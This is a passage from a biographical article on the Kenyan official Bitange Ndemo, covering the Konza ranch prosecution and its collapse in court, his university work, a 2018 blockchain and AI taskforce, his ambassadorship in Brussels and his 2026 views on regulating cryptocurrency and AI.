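The High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Bitange Ndemo v Director of Public Prosecutions & 4 others* (2016) records how the commission's view changed during 2013. In January the commission recommended charges against Ndemo and six others. In August it wrote that two of the proposed counts against him and Mandanji were no longer sustainable, but still recommended charging both men together with members of the tender committee.

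The DPP instead closed the file that autumn and directed that the suspects face administrative or disciplinary action for dereliction of duty. The judgment dates his letter to 2 September in one place and 2 October in another.

### The charges of 2014

Ranch shareholders kept complaining, and the police opened their own inquiry. In March 2014 the police recommended criminal charges against Ndemo and several others, including the ranch's lawyer. The Director of Public Prosecutions then hired Paul Muite, a senior barrister in private practice, to review the files. Muite advised him to charge Ndemo but to use the lawyer as a prosecution witness, even though he thought the lawyer had "clearly implicated himself".

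In September 2014 Ndemo faced five counts in the anti-corruption court:

- two of wilful failure to comply with the law, one of them specifically on procurement
- abuse of office
- stealing
- conspiracy to commit a felony

He denied them all, as Capital FM reported. His co-accused included a senator, Johnstone Muthama, and a former Commissioner of Lands, Zablon Mabea.

These charges were far more serious than the commission's original recommendation. Prosecutors alleged that Ndemo had knowingly joined in a fraudulent sale of land that belonged to individual members, and had shared in about 179 million shillings stolen from them. Ndemo answered that he had set up the tender committee but not sat on it, and that the lawyer had received the purchase money and failed to pass some of it on. No court has found that Ndemo received any of the money.

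### How the prosecution ended

Another accused man, Ronald Musengi of the National Police Service Commission, was the first to win in court. Justice George Odunga held that the DPP could not drop a case and then revive it on the same facts without a convincing reason. The ruling probably ended the case only against Musengi, although The Nation's *Reprieve for Ndemo, Muthama as court stops Konza trial* reported that it ended the case against all nine accused, including Ndemo. The 2016 judgment dates the ruling to 2015 and treats it as Musengi's alone, and Ndemo would hardly have needed to apply separately in April 2016 if the case against him was already over.

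Ndemo asked the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines how officials reached a decision and leaves guilt or innocence to the trial court. Prosecutors argued that he was trying to escape a lawful trial, that he had already given the police at least two statements, and that the DPP was entitled to reconsider a closed file. Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled for Ndemo on 5 October 2016. Her main reasons were as follows:

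1. The DPP reopened the case on the strength of new evidence but never showed it to Ndemo or let him respond. His statements all dated from before the file was closed.
2. The DPP adopted Muite's opinion without question, although the law required him to decide independently. Muite had also drafted the charges while the police were still investigating.
3. The choice of whom to charge was selective. The lawyer had received the whole purchase price and had, in Muite's view, incriminated himself, yet he became a witness. Members of the committee that handled the purchase were not charged either.
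4. The lawyer had stated that he paid nothing to any ministry official. Aburili could not see how his evidence would support a charge of theft or conspiracy against Ndemo.

She declared the prosecution selective, oppressive, malicious and an abuse of process, and prohibited it from continuing. She wrote that Ndemo could not serve as a "sacrificial lamb" for the real perpetrators.

Aburili said she was not judging whether the evidence was sufficient, though she came close to doing so in her fourth reason. That reason is a good argument against the theft and conspiracy charges but a much weaker one against the procurement charge, since an official can break procurement rules without receiving any money. The procurement charge failed with the others because of how the DPP had brought the case, and no court has decided whether Ndemo broke procurement law.

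The DPP appealed and lost. Kenya Law's *Court of Appeal* (2022), an official list of judgments, dates the decision to 21 October 2022. Three judges agreed with Aburili that the DPP had abused its powers, according to People Daily's *Appellate court upholds verdict to drop charges against former PS* (2022). By then Ndemo was an ambassador. No court has tried him on the Konza charges or convicted him of anything connected with the purchase.

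### The directors' convictions

The case against some of the ranch's directors continued. In an earlier case, a court had acquitted three officials of stealing from the ranch. On 4 July, Justice Lawrence Mugambi convicted three directors, David Ndolo Ngilai, Leonard Kyania Kitua and Julius Mbao Nzyuko, of conspiracy to defraud, the Nation reported in 2023. He acquitted them of stealing and breach of trust. Each received a fine of 5 million shillings or two years in prison, and they went to prison because they could not pay.

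The court put the members' losses at 553.8 million shillings, more than half the 1 billion purchase price and about three times the sum in the charges against Ndemo. This matches the part of the price that never reached the members, who received just under 450 million. The Nation also describes the figure as what taxpayers paid for land that nobody had planned to buy, which seems to be a mistake, because the extra 2,000 acres cost 400 million.

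Government valuers had reported that the land was encumbered by other people's claims, but Mugambi said the ministry "pushed on with this transaction without batting an eyelid". He also said the principal conspirators had "filtered themselves out of the criminal justice process", and that their collaborators in the ministry and elsewhere had outmanoeuvred it.

The Nation interprets the judge's remarks as referring to the five people who had won court orders stopping their prosecution, and lists Ndemo among them. The passages it quotes from the judgment do not name him. Even if Mugambi meant Ndemo, the remarks are not a finding of guilt, because Ndemo was not on trial and had no chance to answer them. They are also hard to reconcile with the appeal ruling, which had already upheld the order in Ndemo's favour. The criticism of the ministry is harder to dismiss because it rests on the valuers'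 written reports, which the ministry received while Ndemo was Permanent Secretary.

Mugambi urged the state to recover the money for the shareholders. Munyaka had still not received payment for his plot when the Nation published its report.

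## University, AI taskforce and embassy, 2013–2026

Ndemo returned to the University of Nairobi after leaving the ministry in 2013. He had far less power in his later posts than as Permanent Secretary, so results are harder to trace to him.

### Teaching, columns and boards

According to his CV, Ndemo returned to the university as a senior lecturer, the rank he had held when he left for government, and was an associate professor by 2014. He chaired the Department of Business Administration in 2017 and 2018 and became a full professor of entrepreneurship in 2019. The CV lists 66 master's projects he supervised, about thirty of them from 2014 alone, and many deal with the strategy of a single Kenyan bank or phone company. He had kept up some academic work while in government, since two of the seven doctorates he lists as supervisor date from 2007 and 2008, when he was working on the TEAMS cable.

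His research moved from small traders towards digital business. He published papers on family firms and online farming services, and wrote chapters on internet access and mobile technology for books from MIT Press and Oxford University Press. A 2020 chapter covered attempts to digitise Kibera, a large informal settlement in Nairobi.

He also wrote a weekly column for the Daily Nation. Judging by their titles, most of the columns from 2015 to 2019 were about business, technology or politics, but others covered Chinese fish, silkworms and the case for an ugali machine (ugali is Kenya's maize staple). Some touched on his own record. In February 2017, with Konza already well behind schedule, he wrote that people who disparage mega projects overlook how economies grow. A column that October was headlined "In Kenya, women entrepreneurs depend on men's decisions", a much broader claim than his 2007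 interviews with nine married women could support, though an editor may have written the headline.

From 2013 to 2015 Ndemo chaired the Alliance for Affordable Internet, an international coalition that campaigned for lower internet prices. He also became a senior adviser to two United Nations initiatives in 2013: the Better than Cash Alliance, which promotes digital payments, and Global Pulse, which looks for public uses of big data. The CV lists the titles but doesn't show how much work they involved.

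In 2017 Ndemo joined Safaricom's board, his most important outside post. He had previously set policy for the company, sat on its regulator's board and lobbied for M-PESA. He had left government four years earlier, which seems a reasonable gap, but the seat gave him an interest in some of the subjects he wrote about. In September 2019, for example, he argued in his column that raising taxes on the internet slows economic growth. He may well have thought so before he joined the board, but Safaricom stood to gain from the policy he recommended.

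### Digital Kenya

By the mid-2010s, Kenya's technology companies had attracted worldwide attention, and people had begun to call the country the "Silicon Savannah". In *Digital Kenya* (2016), Ndemo and Tim Weiss, a researcher at Zeppelin University in Germany, set out to document how this had happened and what stood in the way of further growth. The book alternates fifteen chapters by academics and practitioners with fourteen interviews, mostly with founders and investors. The Ford Foundation paid for it to be free online.

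The editors pushed every contributor to defend a specific argument, so the book offers several explanations for why start-ups struggled:

- Marissa Drouillard writes about gaps in the market that start-ups have to fill themselves. A delivery company, for instance, has a harder job in a city where many homes have no formal address.
- Johannes Bramann looks at the difficulty of building a technology sector where resources are scarce, and Marlen de la Chaux and Angela Okune use Nairobi as a case study of the obstacles founders face.
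- Eleanor Marchant examines the mixture of charitable and commercial cultures in Kenyan technology organisations.
- Stephen Gugu and Wilfred Mworia ask whether any existing model of venture capital suits East Africa.

These explanations call for different remedies. More investment would help a company short of capital but would do much less for one that cannot find suitable staff, a problem the software entrepreneur Conrad Akunga discusses in his interview. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, writes in the foreword that the global market is larger than any domestic one, but that new firms may find it easier to sell locally.

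In his chapter on policy, Ndemo describes his entrepreneurial approach to government and argues that innovation comes before policy. The book had close ties to the people it described. Safaricom's chief executive, Bob Collymore, and the ICT minister, Joseph Mucheru, both endorsed it. Ndemo joined Safaricom's board the following year, and Mucheru gave him his next government job a year later.

### The taskforce on blockchain and AI

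In February 2018 Mucheru chose Ndemo to lead a taskforce on artificial intelligence and distributed ledgers. A distributed ledger is a record shared across many computers, which makes it hard for any one party to alter an entry unnoticed. Blockchains, the technology behind Bitcoin, are the best-known kind.

According to Abacus' *Bitange Ndemo to head task force on block chain and artificial intelligence*, the taskforce had three months to say how the government could use the two technologies over the next five years, with further milestones in 2027 and 2032. Its work was also meant to create jobs through President Uhuru Kenyatta's "Big Four" programme, which covered food, housing, manufacturing and health care. Abacus lists ten members. CoinJournal's *Kenyan government forms blockchain taskforce* gives eleven, perhaps because it included the chairman. The taskforce had fourteen members by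 the end.

The taskforce missed its deadline by a long way. According to *Blockchain taskforce ready with report* (Kondo, 2018), its 192-page report was ready in November 2018. Mucheru had remarked that one year in ICT was almost equivalent to five elsewhere, but he did not formally receive the report until July 2019, seventeen months after the taskforce's appointment.

Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya's blockchain adoption* counted twelve recommendations from the taskforce. On AI, the main ones were to invest in infrastructure and skills and to regulate the technology. South Africa Today reported that the taskforce wanted regulation to protect citizens while leaving room for private innovation. The taskforce also saw uses for AI in public services and, according to Telecom Review Africa's *Kenya calls for the use of technologies to fight corruption*, in education.

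The more specific proposals were mostly about blockchain. The taskforce wanted a digital version of the national currency and land registries kept on a blockchain. It also suggested that Kenya try initial coin offerings, in which an organisation raises money by selling newly created digital tokens. *Kenya mulls over ICOs for citizens* (Ogundeji, 2019) quotes its idea of issuing "an infrastructure coin or one that deals with the problem of unemployment". The suggestion was bold because many such offerings elsewhere had already ended in fraud or heavy losses.

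The ministry emphasised corruption most. Korir (2019), writing for the ministry, said blockchain and AI could help because nobody can change their records afterwards. This is roughly true of a blockchain but not of AI, and a blockchain preserves false entries as well as true ones. A better land registry also does little good if officials do not wait to consult it, as happened at Konza.

The taskforce's influence is hard to establish. Kenya later passed a law on virtual assets such as Bitcoin, which is the closest match to any of the taskforce's proposals, but with so many cryptocurrency users it would probably have needed one anyway. Kenya's 2025 national AI strategy also calls for infrastructure, skills and governance, as the taskforce had. Almost every country's AI strategy does the same, so the overlap is weak evidence that anyone drew on the 2019 report.

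The government's approach also drew criticism. *Old Cracks, New Tech*, written by the Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola for an Oxford University commission on AI and good governance (OxCAIGG), evaluates Kenya's policy on AI and blockchain. It starts from the worry that AI has deepened social divisions, partly because the people who build it often do not understand the politics of the places where it will be used. Tamper-proof records would not solve this problem, which is quite different from corruption.

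### Ambassador in Brussels

Kenyatta appointed Ndemo ambassador to Belgium, Luxembourg and the European Union. Ndemo was already an ambassador in October 2022, when the court rejected the DPP's appeal in the Konza case. Kenyan ambassadors need parliament's approval, so his vetting must have taken place while that appeal was pending.

The date of his arrival is less certain. The Nation's *Ruto shuffles envoys to Uganda, UNON and makes new postings*, published in January 2026, puts his service at more than four years, which would mean he was appointed at the beginning of 2022 or earlier. The *Diplomatic List* (2024) of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, gives 28 July 2023 as the day he took up his duties. The ambassadors of Kyrgyzstan, Malawi, Mali and Peru have the same date, so it probably marks a joint accreditation ceremony. Ndemo kept the post after William Ruto succeeded Kenyatta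 in 2022 and replaced many of Kenyatta's other envoys.

The main event in relations between Kenya and the EU during his term was a trade agreement that came into force on 1 July 2024 and gave Kenyan businesses access to the EU market without duties or quotas (KUTV, *Kenya Deepens EU Relations, Bids Farewell to Departing Ambassadors*). Trade ministries and the European Commission negotiate such agreements, normally with support from the embassy in Brussels. There is no good evidence of what Ndemo contributed, and his presence there at the time is not enough to credit him with the agreement. There is also no good evidence of what he contributed to relations with Belgium. Ruto attributes their recent momentum to his own visit to Brussels (Wanjala, 2026, *Ruto bids farewell to outgoing Belgian envoy Maddens*).

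As ambassador, Ndemo published a LinkedIn article, later reprinted in Kenya, about using AI to support African languages. He warned that regulating AI could derail innovation, but also listed "robust regulatory frameworks" among the things Africa needed. Both positions can be right, depending on what the rules require and when they are introduced. He returned to the question of timing in 2026.

### The vice-chancellorship he refused

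Ndemo nearly left Brussels early to run the University of Nairobi. The university was in a leadership crisis and had only an acting vice-chancellor, Margaret Jesang Hutchinson. Ndemo was one of five shortlisted candidates and one of three finalists after interviews on 21 March 2025, according to his statement in CIO Africa's *Prof Ndemo Declines UoN Vice Chancellor Appointment*.

University Council chairman Amukowa Anangwe sent Ndemo a letter of appointment dated 5 May. Ndemo was to start when his diplomatic posting ended. In the meantime, the council named Francis Jackim Mulaa acting vice-chancellor for six months, allAfrica reported.

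Ndemo turned the job down on 8 May, within about a day of the council's public announcement. He objected that the law required the education minister's concurrence (formal agreement), which the council did not have. He had asked Anangwe about this and recalls, in *Ndemo withdraws candidacy for UoN VC* (Mbaka, 2025), that the chairman assured him the ministry was dealing with the matter and the papers had gone in an hour earlier.

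Only Ndemo's account of the conversation is known. If it is accurate, it supports his objection, because the council had issued the letter before the minister agreed. Muriuki (2025), in *'Unprocedural process'*, describes him as declining an appointment, while the Nation's *Bitange Ndemo rejects UoN job over flawed process* describes him as a candidate who withdrew. He never held the office, although some web pages still list him as vice-chancellor.

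His caution is striking because he had built a cable before there was a policy for it. The Konza prosecution may have made him wary of relying on a letter sent before the paperwork was complete.

### Leaving Brussels

Ruto replaced Ndemo on 21 January 2026. Capital FM's *Ruto reassigns Ababu Namwamba to Kampala in Foreign Service shake-up* (2026) reported that Joash Maangi, then high commissioner to Uganda, would take over in Brussels. The official notice said the changes took effect immediately and followed the end of serving ambassadors' terms, so there is no reason to think Ruto dismissed Ndemo over his conduct.

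The date Ndemo physically left is less clear. EEAS's *Diplomatic List* (2026) shows Daniel Tanui, the deputy head of mission, in charge of the embassy from 11 April 2026, so Ndemo had almost certainly gone by then. As of 7 August, the EU's records did not yet show that Maangi had taken up his duties.

By that June, Ndemo was back at the University of Nairobi as professor of entrepreneurship, and he does not appear to have taken another public post since. The Kenyan embassy in Brussels still presented him as the current ambassador on its web pages that month, as did *Amb Prof Bitange Ndemo*, a page from the Nairobi research centre ACTS, in August. The ACTS page is mostly a copy of his old CV, and one sentence switches from "he" to "my years in Government", so it is poor evidence of what he was doing in 2026, including whether he still sat on Safaricom's board.

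### The argument over early regulation

On 24 June 2026, Ndemo told a Bitcoin conference in Nairobi that "innovation precedes regulation" and that regulating too early risked "killing opportunities before they have a chance to mature." Capital FM's *Over-regulation threatens Kenya’s digital finance ambitions, Ndemo* (2026) reported that he had both Bitcoin and AI in mind, though most of his examples concerned money. He thought digital currencies could make cross-border trade cheaper for African businesses, and he wanted payment systems that worked with one another.

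Capital FM's report that parliament was still considering a law on businesses that deal in virtual assets seems to be out of date. Citizen Digital's *Fintech players back regulation to drive stablecoin adoption* describes the law as already enacted, and Tech-ish (2026) reported in April that the Treasury was finalising the regulations. These would require any business handling customers' cryptocurrency to get a licence, appoint a compliance officer, hold capital in reserve and undergo annual audits. By the time Ndemo spoke, the main question was how strict the rules should be.

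Some of the companies that would have to follow the rules wanted them. At another Nairobi conference, on stablecoins (digital currencies whose value is tied to ordinary money), speakers told Citizen Digital that clear regulation would build trust and help them connect to the existing financial system. Wale Osidiende, chief operating officer of the payments company Bitnob, called regulation a necessary foundation for growth. Licences can also help established firms by keeping smaller competitors out, and customers and banks are more likely to deal with a company if someone has checked that it can pay them back.

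Ndemo's warning is most persuasive on the cost of compliance. Tech-ish found about 200 people in one part of Kibera using Bitcoin to buy everyday goods such as vegetables and water. A small company serving customers like these might be unable to afford a compliance officer and a yearly audit. Lighter requirements for small firms would address much of this concern.

Ndemo is less persuasive on timing. M-PESA had to meet the Central Bank's conditions before it launched, and the Treasury's proposed rules would set similar conditions for cryptocurrency businesses. Bitcoin was seventeen years old by 2026, and Ndemo's own taskforce had asked the government to regulate blockchain and AI seven years earlier.

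For AI, the case for earlier rules is closer to Nyabola's. When a payments company fails, its customers lose money, and an audit can often catch the problem in advance. If an AI system treats some groups unfairly, the people affected may never find out, and they may not have chosen to use it. Waiting for the technology to mature would leave them to suffer the harm while it is being tested.
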